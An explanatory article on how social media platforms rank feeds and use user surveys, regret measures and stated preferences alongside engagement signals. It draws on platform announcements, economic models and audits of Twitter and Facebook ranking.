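# Asking Social Media Users What They Want to See: Surveys, Regret Measures and Deliberation as Inputs to Feed Ranking

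## How feeds are ranked and what users can be asked

A social media feed is the scrolling list of posts or videos a person sees when they open an app such as Facebook, X, YouTube or TikTok. There is far more material than anyone has time for, so the platform's software selects and orders it. Most large platforms order posts mainly by predicted engagement. Engagement is anything a user does with a post that the platform logs, such as clicking, liking, commenting, sharing or spending time watching. Platforms also ask users what they value through short surveys between posts and "see less" buttons, and several use the answers to help order the feed.

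Much of what outsiders know about this practice comes from a daylong workshop of 18 people from seven content-ranking platforms, three universities and one institute. In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) reported what the participants agreed on, alongside any relevant public evidence they could find. Some of their claims rest only on statements from an unnamed platform.

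### From candidates to a ranking score

*Recommender Systems 101* (2025), a one-page explainer from the Knight-Georgetown Institute at Georgetown University, divides feed recommendation into four stages. Moderation removes items that break the platform's rules. Candidate generation then narrows what may be billions of items to a pool of promising ones, with little computation and no close analysis of each item. Ranking scores the value of showing each candidate to a particular user in a particular context. Re-ranking adjusts the order for other aims, such as keeping one source or topic from filling the screen.

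X, formerly Twitter, is the platform whose ranking outsiders can see best, because it published much of its code in 2023 and has released later versions since. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, describe the 2023 system. Each time a user opens the "For You" timeline, it gathers roughly 1,500 candidate posts, about half of them from accounts the user follows. A simple model narrows the pool. A neural network then takes several thousand facts about the user, the author and the post, and estimates the probability that this user will reply to the post, retweet it, like it, click on the author's profile and so on. The last step multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

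*S* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*p*ₖ

Here *p* is the predicted probability of one kind of action and *w* is the weight X gives to it. The 2023 weights included 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a retweet and 0.5 for a like. For an invented post with a 2% chance of a reply, 1% of a retweet and 10% of a like, those three terms give

13.5 × 0.02 + 1.0 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.33

A second invented post, with chances of 0.5%, 4% and 30%, scores 0.26 and ranks below the first. In August 2026 X published new weights that cut the reply weight to 5.0. If the other two weights had stayed the same, the first post would now score 0.16 and the second 0.22, so the second would rank higher even though the predictions about the user had not changed.

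Li and Gao note that the probabilities are forecasts of what users will do, while the weights are the platform's judgment of what each action is worth. They add that in a weighted sum, any action can substitute for any other at a fixed rate. Under the 2023 weights, one extra percentage point of reply probability counted for as much as 27 extra points of like probability. The same would hold for a survey answer added to the sum as another term, so a post that a user would probably call a waste of time could still reach the top because of its predicted clicks.

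Real scores have many more terms. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, says that Facebook's feed uses over 100 prediction models. One estimates how likely a person is to find a post "worth your time", and others predict clicks, comments and viewing time. Predictions that the user will hide a post, report it or react to it with anger lower its score. Cunningham and colleagues report that a ranking formula often has hundreds of extra terms and adjustments.

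Published code is not enough to determine why a given post appeared where it did in a feed. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) started from the finished timeline in X's 2025 release and traced each decision back through the code. It found 13 points at which the running system depends on a model, service, list or setting missing from the release. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect.

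### Kinds of signal

Cunningham and colleagues sort the measures that platforms use into six kinds. What they call a "quality metric" appears here as a quality score.

| Kind | What it is | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Retention | Whether and how often a user chooses to come back | Daily active users, sessions |
| Engagement | An action a user takes on an item | Click, like, comment, watch time |
| Quality score | A score for an item that is the same for every viewer and has a clear good or bad direction | Informativeness, toxicity, spam |
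| Item-level survey | A user's answer to a question about one item | "Is this post worth your time?" |
| User-level survey | A user's answer about a session, a period or the platform as a whole, or about a general attitude | A question about today's experience on YouTube |
| User control | A setting that changes what the user sees later | Follow, "see less like this", block, mute |

These categories can be hard to tell apart. Cunningham and colleagues count a like as engagement rather than a control, because other people can see it and because controls change the feed directly. The words "see more" and "see less" appear in both surveys and controls. They are a control on Facebook, where tapping "Show less" temporarily lowers the post's ranking score. A quality score can come from paid raters, a classifier or a fixed rule, and survey answers become one when a platform averages them for each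 item.

A larger difference is whose views each kind captures. A small fraction of users often produces most of the engagement. Controls are open to everyone, but on most platforms only a few percent of users use any besides "follow". The great advantage of surveys is that they go to a random sample of users and posts, though some people ignore them and the answers are few. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long Term User Value* (2025) ranks controls and settings first, as the most accurate evidence of what users value in the long run, but concedes that only a fraction of users adopt them. Cunningham and colleagues instead see more promise, for the near term, in wider use of item-level surveys and in better quality scores.

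### Revealed, stated and reflective preference

The terms for describing what people want come largely from economics. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) gives the two standard definitions. A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from a choice, such as taking an apple over a pear. A stated preference is one that a person reports when asked. Ranking by engagement relies on revealed preferences. If a user watches a video to the end, the system treats that as evidence that the user wants more like it.

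One objection to inferring what users want from what they choose is that choices are an imperfect guide to preferences. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used* (2024) contrasts revealed preferences, the choices people make among the options they happen to notice, with considered preferences, the choices they would make with adequate information, more options and enough self-control. Many users dislike the heated tone of online argument but still engage with outrage. They may underestimate how much it harms them over time, have no good alternative, or give in to the impulse.

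Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) use a similar concept, reflective preferences, in *Compass*, a study of a browser extension for YouTube Shorts. These preferences emerge as people keep considering their goals, their values and how they want a feed to shape their time, whereas people can supply stated preferences on demand. Reflective preferences differ slightly from considered preferences, which are hypothetical because nobody ever has full information and perfect self-control, so no survey can observe them directly. Reflective preferences are what people actually endorse after some thought, and they come in degrees because people can always think longer.

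People's preferences change, and *Solutions to preference manipulation* argues that a system trained to maximize engagement has an incentive to change them, since predictable users are easier to serve. This makes it hard to tell whether the system has learned a user's tastes, the tastes have changed on their own, or the system has taught the user to behave more predictably. Asking users directly does not fully solve the problem, because someone who has used a feed for a year will answer a survey with tastes that the feed may have helped to form.

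### How much reflection each way of asking allows

One-tap surveys leave the least room for reflection. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey that appears in randomly chosen viewing sessions and asks one question, "To what extent does this video match your interests?", with answers from 1 to 5. The viewer decides in a moment, with the next video waiting. Unlike watch time, though, the answer requires the viewer to judge the video. Answers are also easy to collect, and Meta gathers thousands a day.

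Platforms can ask users for ratings some time after they have seen a post. Some ask about the previous session when the user next opens the app, and one of Meta's surveys covers the past seven days. The delay lets people compare their time scrolling with what else they could have done, but they have to rely on memory. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) lists the time between seeing an item and rating it among the things that shift a rating, along with the rater's mood, the wording of the question and the available reference points. It treats a rating as one perspective on an item, taken under particular conditions, and warns against reading it as the true degree of a person's liking. On that view, a delayed rating measures something different from an immediate one, and is better only if the later perspective is the one that matters.

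An interview goes further because it can follow up. Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, start from the difficulty people have in describing the feed they want. Someone who asks for "funny posts" has usually not decided how much sarcasm is welcome. The researchers connect this to psychological findings that people think they understand something well until they must explain it step by step, and that they plan for the ideal case and overlook what could go wrong. Librarians long ago developed the reference interview for the same problem, treating a reader's first request as provisional. In this study, a large language model conducts the interview. It asks what the feed is for, then which topics belong in it, then which features count for or against a post. Its examples and suggestions may also give people ideas they did not have before, which is a risk with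 human interviewers too.

In a group discussion, people hear one another's reasons before they answer, so they can encounter objections they would never have thought of alone. The question also often changes from what each person wants to see to what a feed should promote for everybody. Clicks are poor evidence on the second question. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents* observes that such social values rarely show up as separate choices that a recommender could record.

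Each step up this scale takes more of each person's time and so reaches fewer people. One-tap answers are numerous enough to train a model that estimates how everyone else would answer. A discussion among a few dozen people produces a handful of principles, which someone must then turn into a ranking rule.

### Measures used in the experiments

In their tests, platforms care most about retention, meaning whether and how often users come back. An A/B test randomly assigns users to two versions of a feed and compares the results. Cunningham and colleagues say that a pre-launch test typically runs for one to two weeks. To see whether an early effect lasts, a platform can keep a group of users, called a holdout, on the old version for much longer, typically six to twelve months. The longer comparison can reverse the early result. Facebook once removed many of the quality terms from the ranking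 score for a random group of users. After one month they were seeing around 0.4% more posts than other users, but after two years their activity was lower.

Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes usually shift broad outcomes such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread around the average, and researchers divide effects by it to compare results from different scales. An effect of 0.05 standard deviations is small. If scores follow a bell curve, it would move a person from the middle to about the 52nd percentile.

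Three further measures describe how well a model predicts survey answers. The model picks out the posts it predicts a user will rate highly. Precision is the share of those picks that the user does rate highly. Recall is the share of all the posts the user would rate highly that the model picks out. AUC, the area under the curve, is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen post with a good rating above a randomly chosen post with a bad one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

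### From star ratings to survey models

The public history of surveys in feed ranking is mostly Facebook's and comes mostly from its own announcements. At first the company used surveys to find out what its ranking missed. *Taking Into Account Time Spent on Stories* (Yu and Tas, June 2015) explained that people found some posts meaningful without liking or commenting on them, so Facebook added viewing time to the score. That December, Facebook's *Using Surveys to Better Understand Viral Stories* (2015) announced that a viral post, such as a hoax, might be ranked lower if enough people said they would rather see a different one. *Using Qualitative Feedback to Show Relevant Stories* (Zhang and Chen, February 2016) described a Feed Quality Panel of over a thousand people who rated their feed every day, and a wider survey that asked people to rate how much they had wanted to see a story from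 one to five stars. Facebook began to rank stories by the chance that a user would want to see them together with the chance that the user would act on them. In 2019 Facebook introduced a "worth your time" question, which *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal* (Sethuraman, Vallmitjana and Levin, 2019) reported using for links in May and for photos and videos in August. *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking* (Gupta, 2021) announced a further expansion. Later questions are closer to what platforms want from ranking. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a study by Meta staff, asks whether a user intends to come back for similar content. In January 2026 Meta reported that a model trained on its interest question now feeds into the ranking of Facebook Reels, its short videos. The same month, *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via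 Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) used answers to "Are you satisfied with this video?" to train a video recommender, and noted that such answers are extremely sparse.

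## How far engagement departs from what people say they want

Asking users what they want is useful only if their answers differ from what a platform could infer from their behavior. There are theoretical reasons to expect a difference, and researchers have since measured one on Twitter and Facebook.

### A user with two selves

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) mathematically models a person who scrolls for longer than they would like. The paper assumes that the platform wants only to make its users happy, so any harm in the model comes from misreading behaviour, not from pursuing advertising money. It compares the platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of chips and may refill it, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away.

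Each user in the model has two selves. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item in front of it. System 2 thinks ahead. Kleinberg and colleagues treat System 2's preferences as the person's actual ones, which is an assumption and not a finding. A session runs like this:

1. System 2 opens the app if it expects the whole visit, including any time System 1 will waste, to be worth more than doing something else.
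2. While System 2 is still interested, each item gives it an average benefit of *v*. Each item also costs *W*, the value of whatever else the user could have done with that moment.
3. After each item, System 2 wants to continue with probability *q*. Otherwise it has had enough and gets nothing from later items.
4. Each item appeals to System 1 with probability *p*. When that happens, the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to stop. When it doesn't, System 2 is in control and leaves if it has had enough.

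Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the "moreishness" of the content, after food that makes people want one more bite.

A session therefore has two parts. At first the user wants to be there. This part lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, and each item brings a net benefit of *v* − *W*. Then the user has had enough but keeps scrolling for another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, each at a cost of *W*. Adding the two parts gives

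average session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

average net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

If the net benefit would be negative, the user stays away and both numbers are zero.

Suppose *v* is 1.5, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.9, so the user wants ten items per session on average. The table shows what happens as the content becomes more moreish and nothing else changes.

| Moreishness (*p*) | Unwanted items | Session length | Net benefit |
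|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.85 | User stays away | 0 | 0 |

A platform that measured only session length would see sessions grow steadily up to 15 items, and then the user would quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove more generally that when only moreishness varies, the setting with the longest sessions gives the user no benefit. They connect this result to heavy users who suddenly announce that they are deleting their accounts.

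Better content also makes sessions longer. If *p* stays at 0 and *q* rises from 0.9 to about 0.93, the average session lasts 14 items and the net benefit is 7. The average session is also 14 items in the row of the table where the net benefit is 1, so the platform could not tell the two cases apart by session length.

Longer sessions can also mislead when content takes longer to give people what they came for, like a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. With *p* at 0, raising *q* to 0.95 while lowering *v* to 1.2 doubles the session to 20 items and reduces the benefit from 5 to 4.

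Whether engagement is a good guide depends on the content, which Kleinberg and colleagues compare to junk food and salad. Junk food is very moreish but has little value, and what makes people eat more of it is hard to separate from what makes it unhealthy. With salad, enjoyment and health can go together. They prove that if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value, maximizing engagement gives users close to the best possible result. In mixed cases, more moreish content is also more valuable. Benefit then rises with engagement up to a point, after which engagement keeps growing while the benefit falls.

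### Telling junk food from salad with a small survey

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that a platform use its few survey answers to check whether it can trust its engagement data. The simplest check is whether satisfaction rose or fell when changes to the feed raised engagement. In the example above, moving *p* from 0 to 0.8 lengthens sessions from 10 items to 14 and cuts the average benefit from 5 to 1, so even a rough survey of a random sample of sessions should detect the drop. If satisfaction and engagement rise together, the platform can rely on its engagement data with more confidence.

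Another method, which needs no experiment, is for the platform to ask people after a session how worthwhile it was and compare long sessions with short ones. Kleinberg and colleagues show that, once sessions are long enough, benefit rises with length if *q* is greater than *p* and falls if *p* is greater than *q*. For instance, if *v* is 3, *q* is 0.5 and *p* is 0.7, the expected benefit is highest for sessions of three items and negative for sessions of ten or more. A platform that saw satisfaction rise and then fall as sessions lengthened could conclude that its content was valuable but very moreish, and might help people to stop.

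This method can miss a real problem. In the table's *p* = 0.8 row, *q* is still larger, so the longest sessions are the most worthwhile, even though moreishness has removed four-fifths of the average benefit. Comparing two versions of the feed would reveal this loss. Platforms can also ask people how long they had wanted to stay. If someone wanted to see 10 items but stayed for 14, four were unwanted, and *p* can be calculated directly from that number.

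Among other simplifications, the model assumes that users' tastes never change and that users can accurately predict how much they will get out of a visit. It also cannot show whether real feeds are more like junk food or salad. Economists have documented self-control problems with social media, but finding out which posts cause them requires asking people about specific posts.

### An audit of Twitter's ranking

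Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2018 note in which Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, wrote that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking the platform's rules, even when they say afterwards that they don't like the posts.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, measured this gap on Twitter in February 2023. They recruited 806 people in the United States who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension copied the first ten tweets in each participant's ranked feed, hiding the page while it did so. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed, in chronological order. This second feed reflects people's choices about whom to follow, so the difference between the two shows what ranking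 adds.

Participants then answered questions about all of these tweets, with the two feeds mixed in random order. They said which emotions the author expressed and which they felt themselves. For political tweets, they also judged how partisan the tweet was and whether it was hostile to their "out-group", the political side they do not belong to. Finally, they said for each tweet whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it. Milli and colleagues had registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance. The table gives the main differences between the ranked and time-ordered feeds, in standard deviations.

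| Measure | Ranked feed compared with time order |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the reader's out-group | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader's feelings about the out-group | −0.17 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 |

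The last two rows bear most directly on whether asking users adds anything. Across all tweets, people slightly preferred the ranked ones to the time-ordered ones, so engagement was not a bad guide overall, but for political tweets they preferred the time-ordered ones. The ranking seems to have gone wrong mainly where posts were angry and partisan, which fits with polls in which Americans say that platforms amplify hostile content but should not. Milli and colleagues used the ranking's selections, not each participant's own clicks, as their evidence of revealed preference, so some of the gap may come from Twitter predicting engagement badly.

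In an exploratory analysis, the researchers built a third feed from the same tweets. They scored each tweet 1 if the participant wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if the participant was indifferent and −1 if the participant did not want to see them. They then chose the ten highest-scoring tweets, breaking ties at random. Compared with Twitter's ranking, this feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness, and was less partisan and less hostile.

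The feed based on what people said they wanted was less partisan than Twitter's, almost entirely because it showed fewer tweets by the other political side. It was less hostile because it had fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Readers' feelings about either side were not significantly different under the two feeds.

The side effect may be avoidable. With about twenty tweets and only three possible scores, many tweets tie. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favor of tweets less hostile to the out-group, the feed became much less hostile without showing readers more of their own side. People might also welcome civil posts from opponents, but few may have been among these twenty tweets, half of which came from the engagement ranking. A platform would have many more posts to choose from.

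No one scrolled through the third feed, so the audit cannot show how people would have reacted to it over time. The sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users in a 2020 national survey. In the sample, 53% were aged 18 to 34, compared with 33% in the survey, and 56% were Democrats, compared with 43%.

### Fast choices and slow ones

If clicks mislead because they are impulsive, the most impulsive behaviour should mislead most. *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023), which shares an author, Mullainathan, with the model of two selves, tested this idea by studying prejudice. The reasoning is that stereotypes and gut reactions work quickly, so snap decisions favour people's own group more than careful ones do. An algorithm trained on snap decisions will then learn a preference that its users would not endorse.

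In a laboratory experiment, 981 people chose four films to watch from a list of recommendations. Each recommendation carried a randomly assigned name that suggested the recommender's race and gender. Some participants had five minutes and a countdown in milliseconds, and others had 15 minutes and a slow timer. Unhurried participants were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a film recommended by someone from their own group, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. For hurried participants, the difference was 3.1 points and clearly significant.

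The researchers then trained a small recommender on each set of choices. The one trained on hurried choices placed own-group recommendations 2.7 positions higher than others, and the one trained on unhurried choices placed them about one position higher. In a second experiment, with 753 white men, choices showed no significant own-group preference in either condition, though the recommender trained on the hurried choices again had the larger bias. Agan and colleagues explain that a recommender averages over many choices and can reveal a pattern that noise hides in the raw data. But the second experiment does not confirm that hurrying changed people's choices.

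Agan and colleagues also studied two of Facebook's algorithms. News Feed ranks posts, which people scroll past quickly, and People You May Know suggests friends. In a survey of 300 users, people reported deliberating more over friend suggestions than over posts on all nine measures. In the main study, posts that participants said they wanted to see more tended to rank higher. But among posts that people wanted equally, News Feed ranked those by friends of another race lower. Posts by friends of their own race in the least-wanted quarter ranked nearly as high as posts by friends of other races in the next quarter up. The study detected no such bias in friend suggestions. Agan and colleagues found the same pattern in India between Hindus and Muslims.

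These algorithms differ in many ways besides how carefully people use them, so the comparison is suggestive at best. Ranking by what people said they wanted would have shown Facebook users more of other racial and religious groups, whereas in the Twitter audit it showed users less of their political opponents. Milli and colleagues suggest that people's preference for their own political side may be partly deliberate. If so, asking people to reflect will not remove it.

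Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied 715 American users of X in September and October 2024 for *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. They compared people's general values, such as caring for others or respect for tradition, with the values that a language model detected in posts, rather than asking people about individual posts. They measured the match with a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values moderately well, at 0.30. The posts that X's ranking favoured from among these were slightly opposed to those values, at −0.15.

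The difference between kinds of engagement was more striking. For Democrats, the correlation between their values and those in the posts they engaged with was 0.41 for reposts, 0.25 for likes and −0.07 for replies. For Republicans, the figures were 0.28, 0.22 and 0.06. People apparently often reply to argue. A reply takes more effort than a like, and the workshop participants that Cunningham and colleagues report on generally found high-effort actions more useful for retention. Yet replies, which X's 2023 weights favoured heavily over likes, were the weakest evidence of what people value.

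Epstein and colleagues suspect a feedback loop in which people reply to posts that go against their values and the ranking learns to show them more of those posts. They have not tested this causally, and their data on personal engagement cover only 961 actions from 149 people. Their replication again found a mismatch for Democrats, but a slight match for Republicans.

### Recent field experiments

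Most experiments on live feeds have not compared engagement ranking with ranking by stated preference. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching to the algorithmic feed raised engagement and moved people's political opinions in a conservative direction. This shift strengthens the concern that survey answers reflect tastes the feed has helped to form. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* describes an experiment in *Science* that altered the feeds of 1,256 American X users without the company's help and found a direct effect on political hostility. Neither experiment tested whether people would be better off with a feed ranked by their own answers.

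In *Frictions in News Consumption*, Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman (2026) ran a five-week experiment with more than 3,000 American Facebook users. They changed which news sources people followed, not how a feed ranked posts, and they describe how passively people had accumulated their sources. In the 2025 version of the study, Braghieri and colleagues report that a simple screen prompting people to choose their sources actively had a lasting effect. The sources people followed became less partisan and closer to the ones they said they preferred. At least some of the gap between what people say they want and what they do therefore comes from never having made an active choice.

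### The case for engagement

Economists have traditionally trusted what people choose over what they say. Milli and colleagues mention two of the reasons: what people say may not predict what they do, and respondents may shape their answers to suit the researcher. People can also ask for more documentaries without giving anything up, but watching one takes an hour. They may also describe the person they would like to be, so a platform that relied on their answers could fill their feeds with worthy posts they don't read.

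Self-image is an especially serious worry for the Facebook study, because few people like to admit to preferring friends of their own race. Agan and colleagues reply that participants did not know the study was about discrimination. They add that people gave the same kind of answers about friend suggestions, where no bias appeared. If participants had been exaggerating their interest in other groups, it should have shown up there too. This is a good argument if people flatter themselves equally about posts and friends, which nobody has checked.

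The Twitter audit is reassuring on this point for a different reason. Participants' answers were not very flattering, since they asked for fewer tweets from their opponents but not for less hostility toward those opponents. Someone trying to look fair-minded would presumably have answered differently.

The objection that what people say does not predict what they do is harder to dismiss. The Twitter and Facebook audits recorded people's answers at one moment and did not test whether they would read, enjoy or return to a feed built from those answers. The experiment on news sources is slight evidence against the objection, since people acted on their stated preferences when they had a convenient way to do so. But choosing whom to follow is much easier than changing what one clicks on every day.

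The strongest evidence for engagement ranking is that it keeps people coming back. According to Cunningham and colleagues, several platforms have kept some users on a chronological feed for months or years, and those users spent substantially less time on the platform and returned less often. In 2020 experiments, a mostly chronological feed cut time spent on Facebook by 20% and on Instagram by 10% over three months. Twitter users in a long-running chronological group saw about 38% fewer tweets per day.

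These results show that engagement ranking beats time order, a weak baseline, but not that it beats ranking that gives more weight to what people say they want. The ranked feeds in these tests also used many terms besides predicted engagement, so engagement predictions may not account for all of the improvement. Milli and colleagues add that one experiment on Twitter ranked posts hostile to the other political side lower without reducing how much people liked and shared posts. Platforms may therefore be able to remove some of what people say they don't want with little loss of engagement.

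The model of two selves also predicts that people spend more time on the platform when it serves junk food. Return visits are better evidence, because in the model System 2 decides whether to open the app. Suppose that *v* is 1.5 and *q* is 0.9 as before, but some users have slightly better things to do, so their *W* is 1.1. When *p* is 0, they expect a net benefit of 4 and visit. When *p* is 0.8, they expect −0.4 and stay away, while users with a *W* of 1 still come and stay longer. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore advise platforms to track how many people visit as well as how long they stay. If sessions get longer while fewer people come, the content is probably junk food. Outside the model, people also open apps out of habit or because a friend has sent them a link, so a steady number of visitors is weaker evidence of good content than the model implies.

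## Survey questions about single posts

The checks that Kleinberg and colleagues propose require people to report how good their time on an app was. Platforms mostly ask a single question about one post or video, on a card between posts or over the video. The table lists the main questions that have become public.

| Platform | Question | Answers offered | What the viewer judges |
|---|---|---|---|
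| Facebook, 2016 | "How much did you want to see this story in your News Feed?" | One to five stars | Whether the post deserved its place |
| Facebook, 2019 | "Is this post worth your time?" | In a later version for videos, five answers from "not at all" to "completely" | The value of the time just spent |
| Facebook, 2020 | "Is this kind of post good for the world?" | Good or bad for the world | The effect on other people |
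| YouTube, 2021 | "What did you think of this video?" | One to five stars | The video as a whole |
| Meta, 2024–2026 | "To what extent does this video match your interests?" | Five answers from "not at all" to "a great deal" | The fit with lasting tastes |
| Meta, 2024–2025 | "How likely or unlikely are you to return … to view more posts like this?" | Five answers from "very unlikely" to "very likely" | One's own future behavior |
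| Kuaishou, 2024 and 2026 | "Are you satisfied with this video?" | Yes or no in 2024; satisfied, dissatisfied or uncertain in 2026 | The experience at that moment |
| TikTok, 2024 | Whether the viewer liked a recent video | "I like it", "neither like nor dislike it", "I don't like it" | The experience a moment ago |

### What the viewer has to judge

The same viewer can honestly give opposite answers to these questions about one post. Suppose a friend writes that her father has died. Few readers would say that the post satisfied them or matched their interests, but most would say it was worth their time. They would find Facebook's 2016 question hard to answer, because they did not want the news but are glad the feed showed it to them.

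Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, asks people how satisfied they are with a video while they are watching it. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* argues that satisfaction is the quality of the experience itself, whereas questions about interests pick up fairly stable tastes and questions about values pick up underlying attitudes. The argument rests on the theory of experienced utility, which holds that the way to learn how good an experience is for someone is to ask them about it directly. Kuaishou therefore shows the question at the bottom of the screen once the person has watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point, so some people will be judging a video they have not finished.

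Meta's interest question asks how well a video matches the person's interests. Meta says a good match involves a video's sound, production style and mood as well as its topic. A viewer can find a video dull and still report that it matches their interests, for example when it is a poor tutorial on a favorite hobby.

Asking whether a post was "worth your time" introduces a comparison with whatever else the person could have done. In the two-selves model, a question about satisfaction is about *v*, the benefit of an item, while "worth your time" is about *v* − *W*, the benefit minus the value of the best alternative. The "worth your time" question is therefore the closest of these to what the model treats as a user's real interest, provided that people think about alternatives when they answer.

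When Facebook introduced the question in 2019, it also began asking about people and sources. Sethuraman and colleagues describe a survey that asked users to list their closest friends. Two weeks later Facebook added surveys on how interested users were in a particular Page they followed and how important a particular group was to them. Facebook then looked for patterns in the answers, such as close friends appearing in the same photos, to estimate closeness among users it had not surveyed. Users' answers about their closest friends are probably more stable than their opinions of a single post, although the company conceded that the friends someone wants to hear from may change within months.

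Meta's question about returning asks people to predict their own behavior. Bakhshi and colleagues based it on the theory of planned behavior, a psychological theory that says intentions strongly predict what people do. They contrast it with "worth your time", which asks people to look back, and with the interest question, and they compare how well all three predict whether people return the next day. But an intention to return is not necessarily an endorsement, since people can correctly predict that they will come back to something they would rather quit.

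In 2021 Facebook began global tests asking people whether they found a post inspirational. Gupta explains that users wanted uplifting posts because these could be useful to them outside Facebook. For example, a quotation about community might lead someone to volunteer. A viewer can report that a post is inspiring before anyone knows whether it will lead to volunteering. Facebook also planned to ask whether people wanted more or fewer posts on topics such as cooking, sports or politics, and to ask about posts that drew many angry reactions.

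A person's satisfaction with a post does not show whether it is true or harmful to others. YouTube acknowledges that someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, and it relies on trained human evaluators, not viewers' ratings, to judge such videos. TikTok, however, asks viewers whether a video is suitable for the platform, in a survey described in *USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024). If the viewer answers "no" or "only for 18+", a second page asks for the reason, with options such as sexually suggestive, hateful, violent or spammy.

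### How the wording changes the answers

Several participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues report on said that users often give significantly different answers when asked whether a post makes them angry than when asked whether it would make people angry. They had seen the same difference between "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" Survey researchers have long used indirect questions like these to get around certain kinds of response bias. Someone who does not want to admit to being angry can still say that a post would anger others.

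Answers to the indirect question depend on what people believe about others, and those beliefs can be wrong. A reader may call a post infuriating because they misjudge how the other political side reacts. The better wording depends on how the platform will use the answer. The user's own anger matters when the platform is choosing what to show that user. If it is deciding whether to limit a post's spread, the reaction of people in general matters more, and asking many people about their own anger would be safer than asking a few to guess how others feel.

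The question "Is this kind of post good for the world?" leaves viewers to decide what kind of post they are looking at. A photograph of a queue outside a clinic could be health news, a political complaint or a picture of someone's neighborhood, and viewers might answer differently for each. Meta's phrase "more posts like this" is ambiguous in the same way.

In March 2026, YouTube began asking viewers whether a video feels like "AI slop", on a scale from "not at all" to "extremely", according to Digital Watch's *YouTube enlists users to rate videos as AI slop in content quality push* (2026). "Slop" is an insult, so the word itself can bias answers. The question also combines two judgments, whether AI made the video and whether the video is bad. A viewer who thinks a video is obviously AI-made but excellent has no accurate answer, and neither does a viewer who thinks a video is terrible but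 was made without AI.

Another difficulty is that people rate posts generously. The workshop participants reported that it is hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. They blamed the phrase "worth your time", which sets a low standard because almost any post that someone stopped to read was worth a few seconds. If nine viewers in ten choose one of the top two answers for nearly every video, the survey barely distinguishes a decent video from a memorable one.

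YouTube dealt with this by making four of the five answers favorable. One of its 2018 surveys offered "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding", so a viewer who thought a video was fairly good would choose the second-lowest answer. But a boring video and an infuriating one both get "not good". YouTube's later star survey recovers some of the lost detail by asking people why they gave a video one or two stars. It also asks for reasons after four or five stars, such as whether the video was inspirational or meaningful, and YouTube counts only videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime".

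### How many answers to offer

Questions with more answer options let people express finer differences but take longer to answer. Sengupta, Srebro and Evans (2019), in *Simple Surveys*, measured this trade-off with paid online workers. Each person judged how safe streets looked in photographs, how appealing artworks were or how funny short animal clips were. Some answered yes or no, some used a five-point scale, some moved a slider, and some compared two items at a time. Each combination of subject and format had about 50 people.

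Over the first eight questions, the slider took six to eight seconds per answer and the other formats about four. The researchers then used a few of each person's answers, together with everyone else's, to predict which of two items that person would prefer. The slider predicted these individual preferences best. Yes-or-no answers predicted them poorly but were best at predicting the preferences of the whole group.

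A likely explanation is that when one person says yes to two videos, the answers do not show which is better, but if 45 people say yes to one and 30 to the other, the counts do. On this evidence, a yes-or-no question suits a platform that wants an average score for each post, and a finer scale suits one that wants to personalize. The result may not fully apply to feeds, because Sengupta and colleagues paid their participants to answer at least 80 questions each, while a social media user may answer one survey in months and will skip it if it looks like too much effort.

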